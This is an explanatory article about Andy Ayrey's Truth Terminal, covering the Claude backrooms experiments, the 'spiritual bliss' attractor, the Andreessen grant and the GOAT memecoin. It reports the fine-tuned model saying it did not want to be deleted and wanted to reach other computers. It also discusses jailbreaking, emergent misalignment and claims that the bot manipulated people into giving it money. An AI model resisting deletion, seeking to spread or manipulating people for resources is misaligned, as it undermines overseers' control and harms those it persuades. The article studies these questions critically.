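# Truth Terminal: Andy Ayrey's semi-autonomous AI persona and his ideas about AI and memes

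## The Infinite Backrooms: what happened when Claude talked to Claude

Truth Terminal is a language model that Andy Ayrey, an artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, trained on his conversations with AI systems. In mid-2024 he connected it to an account on X (formerly Twitter). Within weeks, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, its posts about an obscene mock religion inspired GOAT, a cryptocurrency that traders eventually valued at more than a billion dollars. The religion predated Truth Terminal and came out of the Infinite Backrooms, an experiment Ayrey began in March 2024 in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus exchanged messages automatically.

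### How a language model comes to play a character

A language model is a program that continues text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) uses the example "Once upon a time". Given this text, the model computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next, and "there" gets a high probability. The software draws one word from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this can produce a story of any length. The model does nothing between replies, and in the systems of early 2024 no content could pass from one conversation to another.

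A base model is trained on a vast body of human writing and only continues text, so it makes a poor helper. Blake Dodge, who profiled Ayrey for Pirate Wires in 2025, writes that a base model might follow a request for homework help with a remark about having to finish tonight, since that is a plausible next line. Companies therefore fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often with human raters scoring the answers. Chat software lays out the exchange like a theatre script, and the fine-tuned model supplies the assistant's lines. A model's persona is the character it plays consistently in its output.

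The assistant is only the role a model usually plays, and the same model can play others. A jailbreak is prompting that moves a model out of its trained assistant behaviour. Shanahan and Singler think the word, which comes from computer security, is misleading because it suggests a break-in. They write that much of the practice has more to do with setting the mood of a conversation, and Shanahan once got past a refusal by ordinary argument.

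Ayrey was interested in jailbreaks mainly as a way to find new ideas, not to get forbidden instructions. He thinks in terms of memes, units of culture that spread as people copy them from one another, often with changes. He reasons that most new ideas are recombinations of old ones and that nothing recombines ideas on the scale of a language model, so a model without its usual assistant behavior should produce combinations that nobody has thought of yet. The premise is open to doubt, since a new combination may be worthless, but it explains why he wanted large amounts of strange text.

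### The setup of March 2024

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models, including Opus, on 4 March 2024. Ayrey started talking to Opus through Anthropic's developer interface and found that, with gentle prompting, it would talk freely about consciousness, sex and disappearing into the void. According to Dodge, Ayrey automated the conversations partly to free up his evenings. He announced the result on X on 19 March.

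The conversations took place between two instances of the model, which are separately running copies, each with its own text to read. Ayrey's prompts to one instance were full of talk about self-awareness and consciousness. The other was instructed to act as a computer terminal, where a user types commands and reads the computer's replies as plain text. Software passed messages between them. The first instance wrote a command, the second made up the computer's output, and that output became the first one's next input. Because there was no real computer behind the terminal, the first instance could request anything. Ayrey published the logs on a website, which held more than 200 of them within the first weeks, according to Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms*.

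The terminal idea came from Karan Malhotra, founder of the AI company Nous Research. Four days earlier, he had posted a prompt called WorldSim, which turned Claude into a fictional computer that could create worlds. The prompt circulated among a loose group of people on X who spent that spring drawing odd behaviour out of Claude 3 Opus, including the pseudonymous Janus, who posts as @repligate. Outsiders had trouble telling what Janus was doing. Shanahan, who was doing something similar, described it as studying "an exotic mind-like artefact", pushing at philosophical concepts, making performance art and having fun, all at once, and Janus agreed with all of this. Roko Mijic called it engagement farming.

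Accounts differ on how Ayrey set up the first instance in the backrooms, which matters for interpreting the conversations. Dodge says he primed it with heady themes, whereas Know Your Meme says he left it in its default state. At least one early conversation had a start that was far from neutral, with a human greeting the model warmly, mentioning how much another instance got out of the experience, and inviting it to explore the boundaries of its own cognition.

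### Nine thousand conversations and one gospel

The collection grew to about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Dodge that in roughly a third of them the instances converged on concepts from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. They wrote scenes in which they evaporated into a void and lost their separate selves, or tried to fuse and finish each other's sentences. Janus had remarked on the recurring themes on the day the site opened. Ayrey gave no rule for what counts as convergence, so his figure shows little more than that it happened often. Some fans took the logs as a sign that the models were becoming conscious. Shanahan and Singler see little reason to take such output at face value, and suggest thinking of the model as playing a character who discusses its own consciousness.

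In one conversation, the two instances made up a religion around "goatse", a sexually explicit photograph of a man that shock sites made notorious in the early years of the web. The text, the Goatse Gospel, is a parody of mystical scripture. In it, contemplating the image reveals the nature of existence, because "the profane is the sacred, the sacred profane". The photograph is new, but most of the gospel's ingredients are typical of this model. It borrows "I Am That I Am", the Alpha and the Omega and a cosmic dance, and Shanahan and Singler list close parallels to all three from a conversation Shanahan had with Claude 3 Opus on other subjects in the same month. Dodge mentions that Ayrey had at some point asked Claude for goatse jokes, but not whether this came before the gospel, so human influence cannot be ruled out.

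Ayrey recognised the tone at once from the web forums he had grown up on and thought the gospel "quite a sticky meme". On 20 April 2024, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, he published a paper about it, *When AIs Play God(se): The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism*, with Claude as co-author. The paper argues that large language models can give rise to religious belief systems of their own, hence "LLMtheism", and uses the Goatse material as its example. Ayrey gave the paper a joke letterhead, the Department of Divine Shitposting at the University of Unbridled Speculation, so it is unclear how much of the argument he meant as research.

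The claim goes too far in describing the models themselves. Neither instance carried anything out of the conversation, so the religion had no adherent, not even a simulated one, until people read the log. The claim has held up better as a description of what can happen afterwards. Ayrey later described the affair as a study in "memetic contagion", his term for ideas made by AI systems spreading through people and other models, and in "the tail risks of unsupervised infinite idea generation". A tail risk is an improbable event with large consequences. One gospel in 9,000 conversations fits that description if somebody reads through them and picks it out.

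### The model or the prompts?

No instance could see any other conversation, so a theme that recurs across thousands of logs must come from the model's training or from the prompts the conversations shared.

Shanahan and Singler's material is good evidence that the prompt shapes how Claude talks. Shanahan held two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. One began with a short, playful request and stayed measured and philosophical. The other began with a fictional terminal in Malhotra's style and turned ecstatic, with gods, prophecies and capital letters. Claude took up whatever Shanahan introduced, such as a whisper, a cup of tea or the name of Maitreya, the future Buddha, and introduced no imaginary objects of its own. When he stopped whispering, so did Claude. If the backrooms worked the same way, much of their mysticism came from Ayrey's prompts.

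A small test in *Is Claude a mystic?*, a 2024 blog post, counts against this. Claude Opus was asked to run a text adventure about a quest for a banana, and the game drifted into talk of the fabric of reality and a cosmic dance of creation and destruction. The evidence is thin because the post shows only selected parts of a single long run. A follow-up, *Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism*, adds that the tone differed markedly from what Janus and another experimenter, John Pressman, had reported.

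The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, provided much better evidence in May 2025. Anthropic had run 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two instances of the model, with a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact. In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the instances quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space to represent silence. The transcripts contained the word "consciousness" 96 times on average, and one contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

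Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state in which a system keeps ending up from many different starting points. The company had not intentionally trained for it and had seen it in other Claude models too; a footnote points to posts by Janus. In automated safety tests, about 13 per cent of interactions reached this state within 50 turns, even when the model had a task or role to play, sometimes a harmful one. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, following the philosophy and the thanks but before any bliss. The full effect seems to need a conversation in which the instances have nothing left to do and cannot stop, as in Ayrey's endless loop.

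In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish compared these results directly with the backrooms. Both had seen such transcripts online and assumed they were heavily steered. Fish then designed conversations to lead the model as little as possible, and nearly all of them took the same course. Bowman tried the opposite, writing prompts in the spirit of the backrooms in the hope of getting their mixture of end-times prophecy and computer terminal. He got almost none of it, and the conversations turned to bliss instead.

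Bowman imitated the original prompts rather than reusing them, and Claude Opus 4 is a different model from Claude 3 Opus, so his failure is not decisive. Still, it suggests that the pull towards consciousness and Eastern spirituality comes from the model, while the prophetic terminal prose owes a great deal to Malhotra's prompt and its descendants. Ayrey's setup may even have held the bliss back. Bowman notes that a prompt which steers the conversation elsewhere prevents it, and a fictional computer with files to open gives two instances something else to do. That would fit with Ayrey counting only a third of his logs as spiritual, though his count and Anthropic's measure different things in different models.

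### A slight bias, many times over

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed an explanation for this pull towards spiritual content in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, comparing it to a drift in generated images. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image and fed each result back in, the figures ended up, after many rounds, as grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander supposes that ChatGPT has a bias towards diversity that is too faint to notice in one image but compounds with every round. Two Claudes in conversation form the same kind of loop, since each builds on what the other has just written. To use a made-up figure, if every reply carried 10 per cent more spiritual content than the message before it, nobody would notice the step, but thirty replies would multiply the content seventeenfold.

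Alexander traces the bias itself to Claude's character. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and a model that has learned about people from their writing fills in the other traits that tend to go with these. Alexander calls the result "kind of a hippie". Claude still answers a question about flatworm genetics by talking about flatworm genetics, because the question keeps it on the subject, but two instances talking without a subject have nothing to limit the bias.

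Bowman finds Alexander's account about right. Fish is less satisfied. He can see that some tendency would grow to an extreme, but not why it should be this one nearly every time. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each instance exaggerates the other, the conversation should become more and more manic, yet long runs wind down into near-empty turns and perhaps a single candle emoji. Fish agreed that the conversations pass through distinct phases that simple extrapolation would not predict. Alexander's account explains how a small tendency grows large but not why the conversations follow this course, and Anthropic had no fuller explanation.

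Later models complicate the "hippie" half of the theory. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had six models, each from a different company, talk to themselves for 60 messages. Several converged on the bliss state, and only one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was Anthropic's. So the bliss state does not depend on the character Anthropic gives Claude, unless the other companies give their warm, curious assistants much the same one. The models also gave safer answers to benchmark questions after these dialogues, and the bliss state was associated with the safest answers.

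A second instance may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted single models to keep attending to their own processing, and models from different families gave strikingly similar descriptions of an inner state, though the prompt had supplied the subject. Pairs of different models get stuck as well. The blog post *Where does Sonnet 4.5's desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* includes a long exchange between Claude Sonnet 4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2, which were free to discuss anything. They start with the nature of consciousness and escalate in the same tone, through "cosmic comedy" to consciousness giggling at itself. The post treats this as what normally happens when two models talk without instructions, and bliss as one example of it.

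The main topic of Claude's conversations with itself has varied from model to model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests for its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the most common main topic in 200 self-conversations for each of several models. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent), performativity for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46 per cent), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about half) and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (about half). The Opus 4 figure is lower than the 90 to 100 per cent above because it counts only conversations mainly about consciousness, while the earlier figure counts all those that touched on it.

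## Building Truth Terminal and winning the Andreessen grant

By June 2024, Ayrey had spent three months talking to Claude, and he decided to train a model on the conversations. He wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude endlessly in his place. Until then he had only prompted Claude. Fine-tuning would change the model itself, so the resulting character would be present from the start of every conversation.

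### The training data and the coding error

Ayrey started from Llama, a family of Meta models. Anyone can download their parameters, the internal numbers that fine-tuning adjusts. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, Agnew identifies the model as the 70-billion-parameter version. Ayrey told Agnew that "maybe 500 megabytes" of text had been enough for the model to absorb his way of seeing the world.

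At about six bytes a word, 500 megabytes comes to some 80 million words, more than anyone could type in three months, so if the figure is right, Claude or somebody else wrote most of them. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, describes the data as about 500 of the strangest backrooms conversations plus Ayrey's paper on AI religions. Those conversations would have to average a megabyte each, or more than 160,000 words, to fill 500 megabytes, so one figure of 500 may be a garbled version of the other. The reconstruction is also unreliable on technical points. It describes Ayrey as fine-tuning Claude, but a reader pointed out in a comment that he only prompted it.

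Andreessen gave another description of the training in October 2024, on a podcast with his business partner Ben Horowitz. In ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), a reworded translation of the episode, he says that Ayrey first trained the model on himself, then added a large amount of material on internet culture and the theory of memes. He believed this material included the complete works of the philosopher Nick Land and writings by the media theorists Jean Baudrillard and Marshall McLuhan. If he was right, the training material would explain the model's preoccupation with memes.

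Ayrey blames Truth Terminal's bad manners on a mistake. He told Pirate Wires that his code oversampled the occasions when something he said had made Claude refuse, such as a request for minion memes about goatse. Oversampling means including some examples in the training data more often than they occurred. If 50 of 1,000 exchanges ended in a refusal and the code included each of those 40 times, they would make up about two thirds of the training data. Since Truth Terminal was meant to speak Ayrey's lines, it would mostly have learned the ones that Claude refused.

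So the earnest, curious side of himself that Ayrey had hoped to reproduce was in the minority. The model was crude, bleak and attention-seeking, and talked like the teenage Ayrey, who had grown up on web forums and annoyed other players in World of Warcraft. Ayrey had already told Agnew, in vaguer terms, that he had trained it on "a sort of corruption" of his chats. Both accounts come from Ayrey, and nobody else has described the faulty code.

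Ayrey's first conversations with the model unsettled him. It spoke as he did, and told him that it didn't want him to delete it, that it felt sad when he turned it off after playing with it, and that it wanted to get onto other computers. Some of what it wrote was so personal that he expected to lose a week's sleep. He told Agnew that it "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler", and that its humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. One result was the X account, which he set up so that the model could plead its case to the world.

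### The start date and the Llama version

Truth Terminal's X account started in mid-June 2024. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) reproduces its first post, dated 17 June: "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024), a news story from 10 July, also dates the account to mid-June. Pirate Wires, in a profile published the following March, places both the idea for the model and the account in July 2024, which is too late. It probably conflated the launch with the grant.

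The same slip would explain its figure of 8,000 followers in the first week. The Information reports that the account had only a few dozen followers before Andreessen found it. In a backrooms conversation after the grant, Truth Terminal introduced itself as having 8,500, so most of the audience seems to have come after Andreessen found the account.

The Llama version is less certain. Agnew and Andreessen give only the model's size, 70 billion parameters. The LessWrong reconstruction names Llama 3.1, but Meta released that on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the first post and about two weeks after the grant, so the account cannot have started on it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in the 70-billion size, and Llama 3, released in April, is the most likely candidate. Ayrey may well have moved to 3.1 later, in which case the account was running on a slightly different model by the time it endorsed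 a cryptocurrency in October.

### Was this emergent misalignment?

A few months after Truth Terminal became famous, an experiment produced something that looks very similar. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short coding exchanges. In each one, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored or whom to invite to a dinner party. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers stated that AI should enslave humans, and others offered harmful advice.

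The controls make the result interesting. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did one fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The code in this second control was as bad as in the main experiment, and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. Plausibly, the model learns what kind of character would write such answers and then plays that character everywhere.

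This much applies to Truth Terminal. People who keep asking a polite assistant for obscene memes are a recognisable type, and a model trained on a great deal of internet text can predict how they talk about other things.

The comparison is weaker beyond that point, because Betley and colleagues trained on code and found the change in conversation, while Ayrey trained on provocative conversation and got more of it, as fine-tuning normally does. The plea against deletion and the wish to reach other computers are better candidates for a broad change, since crude jokes wouldn't be expected to produce them. But the model could have learned those from the data too, given what Ayrey and the backrooms instances usually talked about.

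To find out, Ayrey would have needed a second copy trained on the same conversations with the code corrected, a fixed set of questions for both copies, and a count of every answer. He had one model, and the public saw only the output he let through. Emergent misalignment may therefore describe part of what happened, but the case adds no evidence for it. Betley and colleagues also distinguish their effect from jailbreaking. Models they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so far more readily than the insecure-code models, but gave misaligned answers to the open questions much less often. How politely a model talks does not show whether it is harmful.

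### From prompt to post

Truth Terminal can only produce text, so it posted on X through a simulated computer terminal, like the one used in the backrooms. Software showed the model a text screen with a list of commands, including one for posting. Ayrey also had the model converse with Claude, and Andreessen says it received replies to its posts and material saved from earlier sessions. Anyone who replied to the account could therefore introduce an idea to the model.

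The LessWrong reconstruction includes the text from which the model produced one early post. The text begins with an example of the posting command, which takes a message in quotation marks and, optionally, the address of an image. Next is a warning in capitals that the model sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and must always remember to return to Twitter, and that the posting command is its "best friend". The text ends with a label for the agent whose turn it is, and the model continues it by writing the command and a message.

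In the message, the narrator recounts a dream of being a machine learning model caught in a loop. The model was trying to learn the board game go, but every move repeated the last three games, and any attempt to change its parameters ended in an error. The narrator was relieved to wake up, and the post ends, "I am very grateful to be human."

The theme of this post came from the prompt, which described the model as getting stuck on one thread of thought. The model added the go game, the dream and the punchline. Readers on X could not see the prompt, and without it the post reads like a machine confessing to something, with a good joke at the end.

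Software or a person has to carry out a command on a simulated terminal before anything is published. According to the reconstruction, the model posted autonomously from 17 June, but Ayrey wrote in mid-July that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". Walker's story describes Ayrey prompting the model and then posting what it wrote.

Ayrey also chose among alternatives. Because chance affects every word the model produces, running the same text twice gives different continuations, or branches. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects branches, picks out the salient parts and works his way down "into branches of novelty". Each branch he keeps becomes the text that the next ones continue, so his choices accumulate. If he chose among three continuations at each of five points, the reader would see one of 243 possible paths.

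Selection of this kind can make a model look much better than it usually is. If each continuation has a one-in-twenty chance of being funny, twenty attempts have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one funny result. Ayrey did not tell Agnew how many branches he generated per post, so nobody can judge the model's usual quality from the feed. Credit for the wit of the published posts belongs partly to the person who chose them. Ayrey was open about this. He asked Agnew where the agent was in all of it, and mentioned the model, the ideas and the bot as candidates.

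Ayrey also held back harmful material. In July 2024, International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported him saying that the "tweets are its own" and that he filters them for "isms and infohazards". The "isms" are presumably racism, sexism and the like, and an infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. He was still filtering in 2025, when he told Pirate Wires about material he does not let Truth Terminal post, some of which made him think that a specialist in childhood trauma could help.

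By October 2024 the controls may have been looser. In *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, an article for the Daily Dot, Ettinger reports that Ayrey had the account's login but said he did not write posts himself, and that he had deleted just two, both showing the goatse photograph. The deletions imply that those posts had already gone out. Ettinger adds that Ayrey was watching the model in real time to reinforce its learning. If this means that approved posts went back into the training data, his choices were shaping the model as well as the feed.

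"Semi-autonomous" is a fair description of Truth Terminal. The model supplied the wording, and nobody dictated its jokes or opinions, but Ayrey built the screen it read from and chose among its continuations. In the summer of 2024, he also decided whether anything was posted.

The filter also undermines a more alarming interpretation of the early posts, that they show a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger sets it off. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, which interprets them this way, the account never mentioned goatse between 17 June and 4 July. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to a board on the forum 4chan. The word appeared on 8 July, after a user had written to the account about "deep shitposts", and the account used it regularly from then on. (Know Your Meme dates this first appearance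 to 7 July, which may only reflect a time zone difference.)

But the published feed cannot show that a behaviour was dormant, because Ayrey chose what went into it. The model may have been writing about goatse since the first day. It had trained on his jokes about the subject and, if the reconstruction of the data is right, on his paper about the Goatse Gospel. A user who brings up shitposting gives such a model an obvious cue. Once the word had appeared in posts and replies that the model would read again, the model was likely to keep using it.

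### Andreessen's $50,000

Andreessen got involved almost as soon as the new theme appeared. Ayrey had posted an image of what Truth Terminal said it would do with $5 million. On 8 July Andreessen shared it with the comment "FREE @truth_terminal", and the account replied by repeating its plan. It then announced that the two of them were discussing "buying me and releasing me". The rest of the exchange took place publicly over the next day or two.

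According to International Business Times, Truth Terminal first said that it was not for sale. It wanted a "mandate" that people would respect its intentions, which were to make fart jokes, write poetry and contemplate the "goatse singularity". Andreessen replied that he had thought it wanted to buy him. The account said that it had at first, but that it now preferred an arrangement requiring him to release it, or an equally good model, as open source. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed to reach its goals.

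The reply listed three things:

- "a CPU to call my own";
- $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", meaning further fine-tuning;
- $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", in case something impaired its ability to make money.

Truth Terminal also proposed a stipend for its creator, who had been looking after it. The two priced items total $30,000 to $45,000, so a $50,000 grant left at least $5,000 for the processor and the stipend. The budget is surprisingly sensible except for the processor. A model with 70 billion parameters normally runs on several graphics chips, so a CPU of its own would have been little use.

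The other conditions are less consistent. The account planned to launch a crypto token that could be bought only by people who had engaged with the account enough, reasoning that only they could sabotage it later. Yet Walker quotes it demanding protection from "tokenisation" and "commodification". It accepted the offer on the understanding that it would make money only in ways that suited its core goals. When Walker asked about its plans for the grant, it proposed making Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then getting him elected prime minister of New Zealand, and put the chances above 50 per cent.

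Andreessen called the terms "acceptable", asked for a bitcoin address and sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, slightly more than $50,000. Walker dates the payment to the evening of 9 July. On the podcast, Andreessen said he had thought of sending a term sheet, the outline of an investment, before he realised that a random bot was nothing to invest in. He found it funny and at first suspected that Ayrey was a comic genius writing the posts himself, but the logs Ayrey sent convinced him otherwise. Such logs are decent evidence that a model produced the text, but weaker evidence about how Ayrey selected it, unless they include the branches he discarded.

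Ayrey's selection of posts matters more here than it would in an ordinary joke, because he stood to benefit. He has said that he was supervising all posts at the time of the negotiation with Andreessen, and one line in it asked for money for him. Nothing indicates that he steered the model towards this request, and a character modelled on a friendly chat partner might easily ask for a present for its maker. Still, the description "the bot negotiated a grant" leaves out that Ayrey decided what to publish.

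### Who held the wallet

Andreessen recalled that Truth Terminal at first wrote as though it had an "exocortex", an external brain on the internet that could carry out tasks for it, and as though this included a bitcoin wallet, when it had neither. Ayrey then started to build what the model had described and, according to Andreessen, gave it access to a real wallet.

It is doubtful that Truth Terminal had access to the wallet. Ettinger could not tell in October 2024 how the model was interacting with it, "if at all", and found that whoever controlled it had moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. The weekend before, Ayrey had said he was going to add software that would let Truth Terminal see its balance and act on it, which implies that the model was not yet managing its own money. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, the bitcoin went to Ayrey's wallet, and Andreessen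 himself conceded that the grant amounted to sending money to Ayrey. Conor Grogan, a director at the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help the model generate a secure wallet, but only after the payment.

This matters for the best-known story about what happened after the grant, which Andreessen was still telling in a 2026 interview. In his story, Truth Terminal was frustrated that it could not make images, so it negotiated with Ayrey and paid him $1,000 of the grant to connect it to an image generator. The detail already appears in the podcast, which *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) dates to 22 October 2024, three months after the grant, so he did not invent it in hindsight.

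Andreessen's memory for the order of events was poor even then. In ChainCatcher's translation, he says that he found the account in late spring and exchanged private messages with Ayrey for months. He also says it had been active for eight or nine months, which would put its launch before the release of Claude 3 Opus. The account was three weeks old when he made the grant. Some of these errors may come from the translation, which also turns "goatse" into "gochi".

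The images are real. Pirate Wires shows some of Truth Terminal's art, and the LessWrong reconstruction also mentions its pictures. But Andreessen is the only source for the $1,000 payment. The needs that the account listed in July included a stipend for Ayrey but not image generation, and none of the reports from 2024 traces a transfer of that amount. If the payment was made, Ayrey most likely sent it himself, from a wallet he controlled, because the model had written that he should.

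## The GOAT memecoin and the dispute over who acted

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on a joke or a meme. Its owners have no claim on a business or its earnings, so its price depends on how much attention it gets and whether people expect others to buy. In October 2024, a stranger created the GOAT memecoin, based on Truth Terminal's posts about goatse, and people have disagreed since about the model's role in its rise.

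### From a post to a coin

On 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal announced a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus and vowed to keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence". Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)* records that a user called @EZX7c1 created a coin of that name the same day on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain. The coin, whose ticker was GOAT, cost less than $2 to issue, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024).

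Anyone can reuse a coin's name, so traders identify a coin by its contract address, a long string of characters. Several X users sent Truth Terminal the address of GOAT with the words "Manifestation complete", and holders kept tagging the account. The same day, it called Goatseus Maximus "a great meme that i am happy to see take off". On 11 October it wrote, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." CoinDesk believes the holders' posts had entered the model's training data. But the endorsement came within about a day of the posts, so they more likely influenced the model as part of its input.

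GOAT rose about ninetyfold before the endorsement and more than 160-fold in the five days after it. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* lists its lowest price, on the first day, as $0.0000195, which values all of the roughly one billion coins at $19,500. By CoinDesk's figures, the coins were worth just over $1.8 million in total before the endorsement and $300 million on 16 October. The price peaked on 17 November at $1.36, or roughly $1.36 billion for all the coins.

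Grateful holders sent some of their GOAT to a Solana wallet associated with Truth Terminal. Promoters of other memecoins sent those, hoping the account would endorse them next. Pirate Wires describes thousands of memecoins that fans and scammers made in the model's honour. The most successful was Fartcoin, also inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, which reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. The Blockworks newsletter *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compared the affair to an augmented reality game for "degens", as reckless crypto traders call themselves.

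The attention also attracted a hacker, who took over Ayrey's own X account at the end of October and used it to promote other coins. The hacker didn't need a language model for this fraud, only an account that traders associated with Truth Terminal. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who was "rugging people" (talking up a coin, then selling his own holdings to the buyers and leaving them with something worthless) and who then gambled the money away in online casinos.

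Truth Terminal was easy to pressure. It once posted about a token because someone threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its interactions with crypto accounts.

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation through which human custodians can sign contracts on the model's behalf. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that he and a finance committee sold part of the wallet's Fartcoin to an anonymous buyer on 21 January. They spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT, which they planned to hold long term. The foundation could also use its money to hire staff, make grants and buy graphics chips.

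### What the coin was worth, and to whom

Headlines reported GOAT's market capitalisation, which is the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens. One sceptical blogger used an imaginary coin to show how little this figure can mean. The coin's inventor issues 150,000,001 coins and persuades a friend to buy one for a dollar. At that price, the inventor's remaining 150,000,000 coins are worth $150 million on paper, but only one dollar has changed hands and nobody is offering to pay the rest.

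GOAT had real buyers, but the same caution applies. An X account called AISafetyMemes made the story go viral by announcing that an AI had spawned a coin worth $150 million. That figure was the combined value of all GOAT coins. On 16 October, when the market capitalisation was above $250 million, Ettinger valued Truth Terminal's wallet at just under $500,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. This valuation used market prices, which a large sale would have pushed down.

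How far a sale pushes a price down depends on liquidity, the money waiting on the other side. Much memecoin trading takes place in automated pools that hold both the coin and an ordinary means of payment. In the simplest design, a pool with D dollars and G coins quotes a price of D/G, and its software keeps the product D × G constant, ignoring fees. A person who sells n coins to it therefore receives

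D × n / (G + n)

dollars. Selling as many coins as the pool already holds (n = G) brings in half of its dollars and cuts the price to a quarter.

Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* listed GOAT in 2026 with a market capitalisation of $10.2 million and $523,000 of liquidity. If half of that liquidity was money and the pools used a constant-product formula, they held about $261,000 and 25.6 million GOAT. A holder selling another 25.6 million coins, worth $261,000 at the listed price, would have received about $131,000. Selling every coin outside the pools could not have raised more than $261,000 from them. GOAT also trades on exchanges such as OKX and Bybit, where a seller would find more buyers, but selling the whole supply would still have raised only a small fraction of $10 million.

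The people managing the wallet evidently knew this. They sold the Fartcoin privately to avoid disturbing the market, and made the buyer agree not to sell in a way that would affect the price. In Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, Ayrey describes this condition as the tokens being "held responsibly". A sale by Truth Terminal would have had a further drawback, since traders had bought partly because of its enthusiasm.

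CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* valued all GOAT at $14.1 million in autumn 2026, 99 per cent below the peak and 73 per cent below the level of a year earlier. The lower figure from Solana Compass is probably more recent, because it implies a price below any that CoinGecko had recorded. Any GOAT still in the wallet that was worth $500,000 at the peak would have been worth about $5,000 by that autumn. The X account's following held up better, at least at first, growing from 63,400 in mid-October 2024 to about a quarter of a million the following March.

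### Did the model persuade people to give it money?

AISafetyMemes credited the AIs with the events, saying that two had created a meme and a third had become obsessed with it, "spread it like a memetic supervirus" and was about to become a millionaire. Some readers recognised a scenario that worries AI safety researchers, in which a model with its own goals charms people into giving it resources. The LessWrong post *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events* argues that the case "demonstrates that AI can successfully manipulate markets" and presents it as a warning shot, a small failure that reveals a larger danger in time to respond.

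A million dollars also had symbolic importance. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had proposed testing whether an AI could make a million dollars as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation.

Sceptics objected that Truth Terminal had not made anything. Ettinger quotes an X user, @vulturecorso, who pointed out that the wallet held gifts rather than profits from trading with Andreessen's grant, and that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone". The blogger with the imaginary coin agreed and concluded that the episode revealed a lot about crypto culture and very little about AI.

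The sequence of events separates the two kinds of contribution fairly well:

| Step | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Goatseus Maximus posts, 10 October 2024 | Wrote them | Ayrey trained the model and ran the account |
| Creation of GOAT, 10 October | Nothing beyond supplying the name | An anonymous user issued the coin |
| Introduction to the coin | Read the replies | X users sent the address and kept tagging the account |
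| Endorsement, 11 October | Wrote it | Ayrey may have approved it |
| Rise in price | Wrote more posts | Traders bought and promoted the coin |
| Gifts to the wallet | No known action | Holders and rival promoters sent tokens |
| Fartcoin sale, 21 January 2025 | No known decision | Ayrey and the committee accepted an offer |

It is unclear whether Ayrey was still approving every post by October, and therefore whether he approved the endorsement of GOAT. He denied any part in creating the coin and said he kept his own holding small so that greed would not distort his incentives. The holding still gave him a financial interest in what the account posted.

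People carried out every financial step in the table. This weakens the alarmed interpretation less than the sceptics suggest, because persuasion works by getting other people to act. A swindler can talk a victim into making a bank transfer without touching the victim's account. The dispute depends on whether Truth Terminal's words caused the gifts and whether it was trying to obtain them.

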